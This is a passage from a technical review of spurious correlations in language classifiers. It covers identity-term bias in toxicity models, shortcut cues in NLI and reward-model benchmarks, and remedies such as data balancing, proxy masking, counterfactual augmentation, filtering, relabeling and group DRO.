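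The pretraining test cannot show whether a model picked up a cue during pretraining or during the further training on instructions and human ratings that companies usually do before release. Anyone with a copy of the model from before the further training can run the test on both versions.

"Out-of-distribution" also has no clear meaning for large language models, because hardly anyone outside the companies that train them knows what the training data contain. Comments from a newspaper's website may look nothing like the eight examples in a prompt and still resemble millions of comments in the model's pretraining data. Describing how the cue's relationship to the label changes is more informative, for instance that every comment about gay people in the prompt is toxic, while only 10% of those in the test set are.

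### When the model has already seen the test

Civil Comments, MultiNLI and HANS have been online with their labels for years, so a large model's training data may include the test examples. If the model has memorized an example's label, it gets that example right even when the cue is misleading. Suppose that, without memorization, a model scores 90% where the cue points to the correct label and 50% where it does not. If it has memorized 40% of the labels in each group, its accuracies rise to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94% and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, although the model relies on the cue just as much in texts outside its training data. In general, memorizing a share *m* of the labels in each group multiplies the gap by 1 − *m*.

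Memorization can distort counterfactual edits in the opposite direction. A model may be very confident about a comment it has memorized and less confident about any rewritten version, so its prediction changes even if the cue had no influence. Testers can check this with a second edit of about the same size that leaves the cue in place. If removing the cue changes the prediction more than this second edit does, only the difference is evidence that the model relies on the cue.

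Researchers can also label new texts written after the model's training ended. The new texts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so it helps to test both sets on a classifier whose training data is known. If the language model's gap is wider on the new texts and the other classifier's gap is not, memorization of the old texts is the likely reason.

### Concepts in fine-tuning data and in prompts

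Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested both fine-tuning data and prompt examples, using concepts such as food, price and music in reviews. For fine-tuning, they deleted reviews until a concept appeared with only one kind of label. They trained DistilBERT and Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta released in 2023, on both the original and the filtered data.

Each prompt to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, contained eight example reviews. In the biased prompts, the four examples with the concept all had one kind of label, and the four without it had the other. In the balanced prompts, the labels were evenly divided among examples with and without the concept.

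The table shows how far the biased data shifted the team's measure of bias toward the planted correlation. This measure is a concept's effect on accuracy for favourable reviews minus its effect for unfavourable ones. The averages cover 12 concepts and are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Where the bias was | Concepts that moved as expected | Average movement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
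| DistilBERT | fine-tuning data | 11 of 12 | 6.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | fine-tuning data | 11 of 12 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | eight prompt examples | 9 of 12 | 1.2 |

Llama 2 moved much less than DistilBERT, but the two models differed in training as well as size. The team updated all of DistilBERT's weights but trained only a small set of added weights for Llama 2. The GPT-3.5 result is less certain, because the paper's text and table differ on which way the examples for "service" pointed in two datasets. The figures above follow the table. If the text is right, only seven concepts moved as expected, and the average movement was 0.5 points.

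The largest effect came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When the training data included only "yes" answers for passages about history, DistilBERT's bias rose from 5.2 to 50.6 points, while Llama 2's rose from 0.8 to 2.7. Even with the original training data, DistilBERT got only about 60% right on a balanced test, where guessing scores 50%, compared with about 79% for Llama 2. A cue can help a model more when the model has difficulty using the intended feature.

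GPT-3.5 also showed some bias with balanced prompts, including 11.6 points for shoe reviews that mention style. Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute this to correlations already in the model, which would make pretraining the source. But DistilBERT, after fine-tuning on the original shoe reviews, also had a bias of 11.6 points for style, and Llama 2 had 16.0. The reviews themselves may explain why three models with such different training all show this bias. For example, unhappy customers who discuss style may write more mixed reviews, which would be harder for any model to classify. Editing the mention of style out of each review would help show whether it causes the bias.

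### Planted words, styles and topics

Researchers can rarely tell how strong a cue is in natural reviews, or what else differs between the texts. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, therefore planted cues of known strength. In their simplest case, they added the word "honestly" to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of Yelp reviews with one, two, three, four and five stars, respectively. If the five ratings are equally common, a review with "honestly" has a 40% chance of having five stars and no chance of having one. In a second test set, they reversed the percentages, so every one-star review contained the word and no five-star review did.

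They built seven kinds of cue in this way:

- the word "honestly";
- any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking";
- an opening sentence that says the author wrote the review in a certain country or in a certain city, with different place names in training and testing;
- formal or casual wording;
- the style of Shakespeare or of Hemingway;
- the topic of a second review attached to the first, either a beer's aroma or its appearance, when the task is to rate how the beer feels in the mouth;
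- the opinion in an attached review of the aroma.

They fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on each training set. The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model lost between the ordinary and the reversed test. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label, then averages over the labels.

| Cue | Texts | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | Yelp | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
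| "Honestly" | emotions | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Similar phrases | Yelp | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Similar phrases | emotions | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Country or city | Yelp | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Country or city | emotions | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Formal or casual | Yelp | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Formal or casual | emotions | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Author's style | Yelp | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
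| Author's style | emotions | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Attached topic | beer | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Attached opinion | beer | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

(For Llama 2 13B with formal or casual emotion texts, the paper prints a loss of 36.7, but its two scores differ by 35.6.)

The Llama models lost less than BERT in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They hardly used the country-or-city cue, while BERT applied it even to places it had not seen in the training reviews. But all three Llama models lost more than 30 points when style predicted the emotion of a short comment. Zhou, Tang and colleagues used Llama 2 70B to rewrite these comments in an author's style, and some of the loss may come from that rewriting. On the ordinary test, the Llama models scored only 50 to 57 on the rewritten comments, compared with 66 to 78 on emotion texts with other cues. Presumably the rewriting had removed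 some of the emotion, which left the models with fewer clues besides the style.

Llama 2 13B was worse than the 7B version on every Yelp cue, and Zhou, Tang and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not necessarily more robust. The most dramatic figure in the table, a 56-point loss on "honestly", is poor evidence for this because it was not statistically significant, so the result must have varied greatly between training runs. The losses on the two Yelp style cues were significant and are better evidence, although the significance tests compare each model's results on the two test sets, not the two models with each other.

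These results come from models from 2018 to 2024 that were fine-tuned on data with an unusually strong cue. They do not show how the same models behave when prompted without fine-tuning, or how current models behave.

### Fewer and fewer counterexamples

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest equivalent for toxicity in *Beyond Surface Structure*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on four sets of 4,526 CivilComments posts. In these sets, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the posts, respectively, fitted the rule that a post is toxic if it contains an identity term and harmless if it doesn't. The rest were counterexamples, so the 90% set had about 450 of them.

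Besides accuracy, they measured how much the models relied on the meaning of a comment. They took the test comments that a model had classified correctly and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite each one twice. One rewrite changed the correct label, and the other changed the wording but kept the label. Their measure, the *approximated direct causal effect*, is

ADCE = share of answers that change with the meaning − share that change with the wording alone.

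If a model changes 80% of its answers after the first kind of edit and 10% after the second, the ADCE is 0.70. A model that relies only on identity terms would still flag an insult about Muslims after an edit turned it into a compliment. If the edits keep the identity terms, neither kind changes the model's answers, so its ADCE is zero.

As the share of training comments that fitted the rule grew, accuracy on test comments that fitted it stayed high, but the ADCE fell. On counterexamples, accuracy and the ADCE rose and fell together. This pattern would be expected if both models came to rely more on identity terms. Accuracy on the comments that fitted the rule would not have revealed such reliance.

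Han and colleagues selected comments in a way that weakens the result. Comments that fitted the rule needed a toxicity score above 0.8 or below 0.2, while counterexamples only had to be on the correct side of 0.5. The counterexamples were therefore more ambiguous, and a training set with fewer of them also contained fewer borderline comments. Using the same cut-offs for both groups would remove this difference. The ADCE also relies on Claude to classify whether an edit changed the label, so any identity shortcut in Claude would affect the measurement.

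### Naming the cue in the prompt

If a developer knows the cue, the easiest remedy is to mention it in the prompt. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this on CivilComments with mGTE in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*. mGTE turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, rather than generating text. Without training on the task, one can classify a comment by checking whether its embedding is closer to the embedding of a description of toxic comments or of a description of harmless ones.

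Their method, BEE, first finds the cues. It trains a simple classifier on the embeddings, starting from weights equal to the embeddings of the class names. It then collects phrases from the dataset, discards those related to the classes, and ranks the rest by how much closer they are to the trained weights of one class than to those of the other. For the new prompts, the team added each top-ranked phrase to the description of each class. A comment gets the class of the single closest description. The idea seems to be that a harmless comment about religion can now match a description of harmless comments about religion, so the topic no longer pulls it towards one class.

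| Descriptions | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | 33.1% | 80.2% |
| Class and cue | 53.2% | 71.0% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 20.1 points, but average accuracy fell by 9.2. Neither version is a useful classifier, since flagging nothing would give an average accuracy of about 89% and tossing a coin would give about 50% in every group. The change might come simply from flagging more comments, which probably explains part of the gain among the WILDS baselines. The accuracies for all 16 groups would show whether this happened.

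A model trained for conversation might follow an instruction to disregard something, but an embedding model cannot. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, studied such instructions with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. They drew NLI pairs from three MultiNLI genres (government documents, fiction and travel writing) and assigned one label to each genre. The right answer was the true NLI label when the model was instructed to focus on the logical relation or ignore the genre, and the genre's assigned label when it was instructed to focus on the genre.

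The team fine-tuned the models on these instructions and answers. In the training data, each genre appeared equally often with all three NLI labels, so neither genre nor label could be predicted from the other. Across the test sets, the share of pairs in which genre and true label agreed ranged from 10% to 90%. The trained models followed the instructions with high accuracy on all of these sets. When told to use the logical relation or to ignore the genre, they also scored above 80% on three genres that were new to them. Rephrasing the instructions made almost no difference.

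Without this training, the same models did not change their behaviour when the instruction changed, even with four examples in the prompt. When told to focus on genre, a model that ignores the instruction and always gives the true label will match the genre's label in 90% of pairs if the two labels usually agree, but in only 10% if they usually disagree. The untrained models' scores fell in this way, so they were using the logical relation even when told to focus on genre. An NLI developer wants models to use that relation. The models failed this test because the instructions had little effect on them, not because they relied on genre.

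Genre and label were unrelated in the NLI experiment's training data, so it cannot show whether the instruction "ignore the genre" would work on a model that had already learned to rely on genre. A second experiment comes closer to testing this. It used BBQ, a set of questions that a model may answer from a social stereotype instead of from the text, and models may well have learned such stereotypes in pretraining. After training with instructions about six kinds of stereotype, the models followed instructions about three other kinds about equally well.

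Telling a model to "ignore identity terms" may not work. Developers who only write prompts can test this instruction against a neutral prompt and an irrelevant instruction of similar length, such as "ignore spelling mistakes", comparing error rates separately for harmless and toxic comments. Gains on one model may not carry over to another, as Marchenko and Somov found with optimized prompts. In Wang and Song's test, adding a definition of hate speech did not clearly help Hy4.

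### Mistakes that come with high confidence

Sites often use a classifier for the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people. This works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Garg and colleagues' toxicity model classified "Some people are gay" as toxic with almost complete confidence, so a reviewer who saw only borderline comments would not have seen it.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in models that answer factual questions. Researchers have developed many detectors for *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Some use the probabilities the model gives to its words, some use its internal activations, and others compare several answers to the same question.

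Detectors based on confidence cannot catch false answers that result from a spurious correlation. Suppose 90% of the people in the training data whose surname ends in "-kov" were born in Russia. When asked where someone with such a surname who was not in that data was born, a well-trained model answers "Russia" with about 90% confidence. It is just as confident for the one person in ten for whom this is false, so no confidence threshold can separate the false answers from the true ones.

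To control the strength of the correlation, Wang and colleagues invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city, university and employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise they picked it at random. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on texts about half of these people and then tested five detectors. Some detectors worked well when ρ was zero, but most failed when it reached 0.9. The same happened when they added the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

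They also trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. Models with a stronger surname correlation gave this reply less often and recalled fewer facts about familiar people. Increasing the size from 100 million to one billion parameters did not solve either problem.

The paper gives a mathematical argument that this may be a side effect of generalizing well. The argument concerns kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function to data. With enough training data, such a model becomes confident about any example containing a cue that predicts the label, whether or not it has seen that example before. It stays unsure about examples with no useful cue, including those in its training data. A model that only memorized its examples would be confident about exactly those, which would make it easy to check but useless for anything new.

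Nobody can set ρ in a finished commercial model. For real models, Wang and colleagues instead measured how closely Wikipedia links the people, places and things in a question to those in the model's answer:

overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either.

One study divided questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, into five groups by overlap. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, all the detectors did worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the study could measure only the confidence the models stated and how often ten answers to the same question agreed, so it did not test the detectors that use internal activations or word probabilities. Both measures rose with overlap.

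The results on real models are also less conclusive than those on invented people. Questions with high overlap may differ in other ways. For instance, a wrong answer closely related to the question may be easier to mistake for the right one. Still, the surname argument applies to any classifier that has learned a strong cue. A site should therefore have people review a random sample of confident decisions as well as the uncertain ones.

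### Cues in the data used to judge answers

Developers also use language models to judge the output of others. A *reward model* gives each answer a score, and developers can train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores. RewardBench2 is a benchmark for such judges. Each item pairs a prompt with preferred and rejected answers, and a good judge should score the preferred answer higher. If the preferred answers tend to share some superficial feature, a judge can do well on the benchmark by favoring answers with that feature.

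Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two stages of UNMASK, which propose cues and test them statistically, to each of the benchmark's six parts. Length and formatting dominated in Focus, where nine of the ten strongest cues did not depend on particular words. Headers in an answer were a cue in the factuality part, as were teacher-like openings in the mathematics part. Length mattered even in Ties, whose design should make such features irrelevant, although the odds ratio was only 2.0. None of the 95 candidate cues passed in the part on following precise instructions, which may be free of superficial cues or may contain some that a short line of code cannot express.

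The strongest cue by far was an apologetic refusal in the safety part, with an odds ratio of 161. Every item with this pattern had the same label, which would make a directly calculated odds ratio infinite, so the published figure presumably includes a small correction. The cue is only partly spurious, because refusing is often the right response to a request for help with a crime. A judge should therefore take the refusal into account, but the apology should not matter much. One could separate the two effects by adding and removing apologies while keeping the refusals, and by including harmless requests that should not be refused.

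Ravuru and Srivastava did not run any reward model on the benchmark, so their findings show only that the cues are available. One could test whether a particular judge uses them by adding headers or padding to an answer without changing its content and checking whether the score rises.

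## Changing the training data

The most direct way to repair a classifier that relies on a spurious cue is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. It is worth confirming first that the classifier relies on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to repair film-review classifiers for cues that the classifiers did not appear to use, and the attempt did not help.

| Repair | What it needs | How it fails |
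|---|---|---|
| Add examples that contradict the cue | A list of cues and a supply of correctly labeled text | The new texts differ in style from the old ones |
| Delete the cue | A list of cues | Related words still predict the label |
| Edit texts so that the label flips and the cue stays | Writers or a language model, and a check on the new labels | The edits cover few features and bring in new cues |
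| Filter out examples that look too easy | A trained model | Wrong labels stay in, and most of the data goes |
| Correct the labels | Annotators who understand the texts | Automatic corrections repeat the errors of the model that makes them |

### Adding harmless examples

Harmless comments with the word "gay" were too rare in the Wikipedia data, so Dixon and colleagues added more. For each of the most skewed terms, they aimed to bring the toxic share down to the base rate. If *n* comments contain the term, *T* of them are toxic and the base rate is *p*, the number *A* of harmless texts to add follows from

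*T* / (*n* + *A*) = *p*, so *A* = *T*/*p* − *n*.

For "gay", this gives 368 / 0.096 − 639, or about 3,200. The base rate turns out not to matter. Since *T* equals *N* × *p* × P(term | toxic), where *N* is the size of the dataset, the formula simplifies to

*A* = *N* × [P(term | toxic) − P(term)] = 127,820 × (0.03 − 0.005) ≈ 3,200.

The same calculation gives about 770 texts for "homosexual", 310 for "queer", 260 for "white" and 130 for "muslim". "White" is a far weaker cue than "queer" but needs nearly as many texts because it is much more common. The total for all terms with published figures is about 4,900, compared with the 4,620 texts that Dixon and colleagues added. The two totals should not match exactly, because the published percentages are rounded and one text can contain several terms.

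They took the new texts from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. Raters checked 1,000 of them and judged 99.5% harmless. The team balanced each term separately within each range of text lengths, because a model might otherwise have learned that "gay" is harmless only in long texts.

The team also trained a control with 4,620 random extracts from Wikipedia articles, to check that any improvement came from the choice of texts and not from having more of them. They trained each version ten times. The last two rows of the table add up how far each term's error rate lies from the overall rate.

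| | Original data | Balancing texts added | Random texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

The random texts did not help, so the improvement came from the balancing. But much of the problem remained. If the sums cover all ten runs, a typical term's false-positive rate still differed from the overall rate by about 10 points, down from 15.

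The source of the texts is a weakness because, after balancing, extracts from articles would outnumber real harmless comments containing "gay" by about twelve to one. A model could learn that the word is harmless in encyclopedic prose and still flag it in conversation. The improvement on templates such as "I am a gay man", which don't resemble encyclopedic prose, suggests that this did not happen entirely. The ordinary test set provides little evidence either way. If harmless comments containing "gay" are as common there as in the training data, they would make up only about 70 of its 31,866 comments.

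### Deleting the terms

Removing a word that misleads the classifier, such as "gay", from the training data may not help. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) tested this with BERT on the same Wikipedia comments. Replacing every identity term with the symbol that BERT uses for a hidden word made no difference. An earlier study by Steed and colleagues had found that such deletion works only for models without pretraining.

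Panda and colleagues attribute this to *proxies*, words that often occur near an identity term. BERT's pretraining consisted largely of predicting hidden words from the words around them, so it had already linked "gay" to words like "lesbian" and "sexuality". When the model learns during fine-tuning to associate those words with toxicity, "gay" presumably picks up the same association, even though it never appears in the fine-tuning data. The test sentences still contained the identity terms. Deleting them there too would make the scores equal for every group, but the scores could be equally wrong, as Garg and colleagues found with their placeholder.

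The team's remedy, *D-BIAS*, hides the proxies as well. It finds them with a normalized version of PMI,

nPMI = PMI / −log P(word, term),

which runs from −1 for words that never occur together to 1 for words that always do. D-BIAS hides any word whose nPMI with at least one identity term exceeds a threshold, which the team chose by accuracy on validation data. As a control, they also hid 30% of all words at random. The table gives averages over the identity terms, in percent, and the spread is the standard deviation across terms.

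| Hidden in training | False positives, templates | Spread, templates | False positives, real comments | Accuracy, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3 | 23.9 | 3.6 | 90.7 |
| Identity terms | 7.7 | 24.2 | 3.4 | 90.7 |
| Random words | 7.7 | 23.8 | 4.9 | 90.8 |
| Identity terms and proxies | 1.8 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 89.8 |

Without D-BIAS, the model flagged nearly every harmless template containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic. D-BIAS cut both rates by more than 60%. For "gay", the paper's text gives the rate with D-BIAS as 38%, but a figure caption gives it as about 18%. The lower rate fits better with the reported accuracy of 83%, because half the templates are toxic and a model that flags 38% of the harmless ones can be at most 81% accurate.

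The gains on real comments are smaller. For "homosexual", false positives fell from 8.2% to 3.5%. But average accuracy dropped by about a point even though false positives fell, so the model must have missed more toxic comments. This may be because the proxies most closely tied to "gay" include slurs, "sucks" and "die", which are useful evidence of toxicity.

Deletion does better on some other tasks. Panda and colleagues also trained BERT to predict people's occupations from online biographies. Hiding pronouns reduced the typical gap in accuracy between men and women from 14.5 to 10.3 points, and hiding proxies such as "husband" as well as pronouns reduced it to 8.8.

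### Flipping the label and keeping the cue

*Counterfactual augmentation* adds copies of the training examples, edited to change the correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa, changing no more than necessary. For NLI, the workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Each revision took four or five minutes, and the collection cost $10,778.

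Counterfactual augmentation removes a spurious cue without anyone having to identify it. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are unfavourable. Workers edit a copy of each review to reverse its verdict, but they leave "horror" in place because it is not what makes a review unfavourable. The originals and copies together make 200 reviews containing the word. Of these, 70 originals and 30 copies are unfavourable, which is half the total, so "horror" no longer predicts the verdict. "Dreadful", which the workers do change, remains a good sign of an unfavourable review.

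The table shows BERT's accuracy with the same amount of training data in each pair of rows.

| Training data | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original reviews | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised reviews | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 8,300 original NLI pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 1,700 original and 6,600 revised NLI pairs | 73.5% | 67.1% |

The same workers produced the revised tests and the revised training data under the same instructions, so a model could do well on those tests because it has learned the style of the edits. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. The BERT model trained on a mix of original and revised film reviews beat the one trained on original reviews by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews.

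Flipping helps less with toxicity because toxic comments are rare. Flipping every Wikipedia comment that contains "gay" would make half of the comments with that word toxic, only slightly below the original 58% and still five times the base rate. Flipping only the 368 toxic ones would lower the share to 37%. To close the remaining gap, a developer would need to add more harmless comments, or flip a sample of all comments, with or without identity terms, to move the base rate to one half as well.

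### What the edits leave out

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding edited pairs to NLI training data helped on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs sometimes made models less robust on challenge sets. Since writing an edit takes about as long as writing a new example, Huang, Liu and Bowman saw no obvious value in crowdsourcing edits as training data, though they still considered them useful for testing.

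One explanation, from Joshi and He (2021) in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, is that editing removes the correlation between the label and everything the worker leaves unchanged, including features the model needs. Suppose the premise describes a lady beside her two children, who are having pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". If all workers change verbs, a model learns to check verbs and ignore numbers, so it misses the contradiction when "two" becomes "three". Joshi and He prove in a simplified mathematical model that editing too few of the relevant features can be worse than not editing at all.

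They then sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 pairs.

| Training pairs | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Half edited by replacing words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Half edited by inserting words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each kind of edit improved results on tests of the same kind and worsened them on the others. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed more types of edit without increasing the total, but increasing the quantity alone did not help. Edited data beat the same amount of unedited data on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 examples. With BERT, edited data had an insignificant lead of half a point, but with RoBERTa it was 3.8 points worse, perhaps because better pretraining had already enabled RoBERTa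 to learn from the varied but rare examples in ordinary data.

The edits also strengthened two familiar cues. Contradictions made up an even higher share of negated hypotheses, because workers who have to produce a contradiction often add "not", as the original writers did. Entailments made up an even higher share of pairs with high word overlap. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on unedited data. The "horror" calculation applies only to words that editors leave alone, so it does not cover negation.

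### Edits written by language models

Language models have made edits much cheaper and allow tighter control over what changes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) looked for two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that predict the label, such as "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times and always in contradictions. GPT-5 mini then rewrote only the premise so that the label changed. Because the hypothesis stays the same, every phrase in it occurs equally often with the old label and with a new one, and the editor cannot add another "not" to it. Román Jaimes kept an edit only if both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted it.

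The experiment started with ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained model already fine-tuned on SNLI, and continued training it on 14,631 edited pairs and their originals. In one variant, each pass through the data also included an equally large, freshly drawn sample of ordinary SNLI pairs. Consistency is again the share of cases in which the model gets both the original and the edited pair right.

| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on new contrast set | Consistency |
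|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Edits and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Román Jaimes attributes the 5.3-point loss in the middle row to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities as it trains on new data. Mixing in ordinary pairs recovered most of the loss with almost no downside, so the method is useful whatever caused the loss.

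Another possible cause is the balance of labels. No edit has the label "neutral", so neutral pairs make up a sixth of the contrast data but a third of SNLI. A model that learned to answer "neutral" less often would do worse on SNLI and better on the contrast set, without relying less on the phrases. The contrast set has only 468 edits, and they came from the same process as the training edits. A test on HANS and a control with the same number of ordinary pairs, as in Huang and colleagues' study, would show whether the improvement is more general.

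Filtering edits more strictly seems worthwhile. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters write edits in six languages, then used the edits to train a multilingual BERT. With training data in all six languages, the edits raised NLI accuracy by 1.2 to 2.4 points in English but lowered it by 1.3 to 3.8 points in Swahili. When the original examples were all in English, accuracy in Arabic fell by 2.0 to 5.1 points. Even the gains may be partly due to the larger amount of training data.

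The instructions had asked for edits that change a classifier's prediction, which is not the same as changing the correct label. Wang and colleagues found that edits on a topic-classification task often fooled the classifier while the true topic stayed the same, so the new label was wrong. They list four kinds of error:

- the model returns the original text unchanged;
- it adds a negation that does not produce the intended label;
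- it writes a text that contradicts itself;
- it answers in the wrong language.

Removing the unchanged texts and those in the wrong language improved the results overall.

Minimal edits also lack variety, so *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) allows larger changes. A language model breaks a text into short statements, such as "their burger, feels, incredibly fresh", and changes the ones that determine the label. The method then shuffles or drops some of the others, and the language model writes a new text from the result. In tests on sentiment and NLI, this usually raised accuracy more than the other augmentation methods tested.

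CoBA decides which words to keep by training several classifiers and finding the words that matter most to each. It treats words that matter to most of the classifiers as genuine signs of the label and words that matter to only a few as spurious. This would fail for a strong spurious cue. Most classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments would presumably rely on "gay", so CoBA would count it as genuine. Developers can mark words as spurious by hand, but they then need a list of spurious words again.

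### Filtering out easy examples

Filtering removes training examples that a model finds very easy, on the idea that a shortcut often solves them. It needs neither a list nor new text. Zhou and colleagues tried two filters on the larger of the two Twitter corpora, keeping a third of the tweets each time. *AFLite* trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data, discards the examples that most of them get right, and repeats. *DataMaps* records a single model's confidence in each correct label during training and how much that confidence varies. Developers can then keep only the "hard" examples, on which confidence stays low.

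The team trained RoBERTa-large on each version and measured the racial gap on a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race. The gap is the share of Black authors' tweets that a model flagged minus the share of white authors' tweets that it flagged.

| Training data | Correlation of AAE with toxic label | False positives, AAE tweets | False positives, identity mentions | Racial gap (points) |
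|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.41 | 16.8% | 10.2% | 5.4 |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 9.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.29 | 13.7% | 6.3% | 5.3 |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.53 | 19.5% | 5.9% | 7.8 |
| All tweets, some relabeled | 0.35 | 12.7% | not given | 3.7 |

Keeping the hard examples reduced false positives on both AAE tweets and identity mentions with no loss in F1, but the racial gap hardly changed. For identity mentions, keeping the easy examples gave the fewest false positives, even though identity mentions predict toxicity more strongly in those examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that weakening a correlation in the data does not guarantee a less biased model.

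### When the labels are wrong

Filtering can discard a mislabeled tweet but cannot correct its label. Zhou and colleagues found many annotation errors in the corpus, including a "toxic" label on a tweet whose writer complains, "I even piss myself off". A model that has learned to interpret "piss" sensibly will have low confidence in that wrong label, so the tweet counts as hard and filtering may well keep it.

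For the last row of the table, the team corrected labels instead. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, rewrote AAE tweets in white-aligned English. One tweet asked people to share it "if you fuck with this", which became "if you like this". If the original was labeled toxic but a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, the team changed the original's label to harmless. They relabeled 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets this way. Relabeling gave the lowest rate of false positives on AAE tweets and the smallest racial gap.

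Zhou and colleagues present this as a demonstration and warn strongly against using it in practice. GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and could add toxic language. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84%. At that rate, about 150 of the corrections would be wrong. The classifiers that classified the rewritten tweets were also trained on the original, biased labels. The researchers recommend employing AAE speakers or experts as annotators.

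Before choosing a repair, developers can check for this problem by asking people who know the dialect or community to relabel a sample of training texts that contain the cue, without seeing the old labels. If the new labels mostly agree with the old ones, as one would expect for "I am a gay man", the labels are sound and the dataset needs more harmless examples that contain the cue. If they often disagree, balancing will not help much, because the original annotators would mislabel many of the added examples.

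The test set needs new labels as well. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6 after the training data was relabeled, but the original annotators also labeled the test set, so a model that no longer repeats their mistakes loses points on it.

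## Changing the training method

A developer can also keep the data unchanged and change how the model learns from them. The choice of method depends on what the developer knows. If the examples have group labels, such as "harmless, mentions Muslims", the developer can train the model specifically to improve on the group where it performs worst. If the developer only suspects a particular cue, a second model can account for the cue's influence during training. If the data come from several sources, training can favour features that work equally well in all of them. A developer with none of this information can give more weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong, but usually still needs some group labels for tuning.

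### Training on the worst group

ERM minimizes the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group at little cost. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimizes the loss on the worst group instead:

minimize over *f*: max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

The sum runs over the *n*_g training examples in group *g*. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, which sometimes made training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight *q*_g and adjust the weights gradually:

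1. Draw an example from a randomly chosen group and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η controls the size of the adjustment.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

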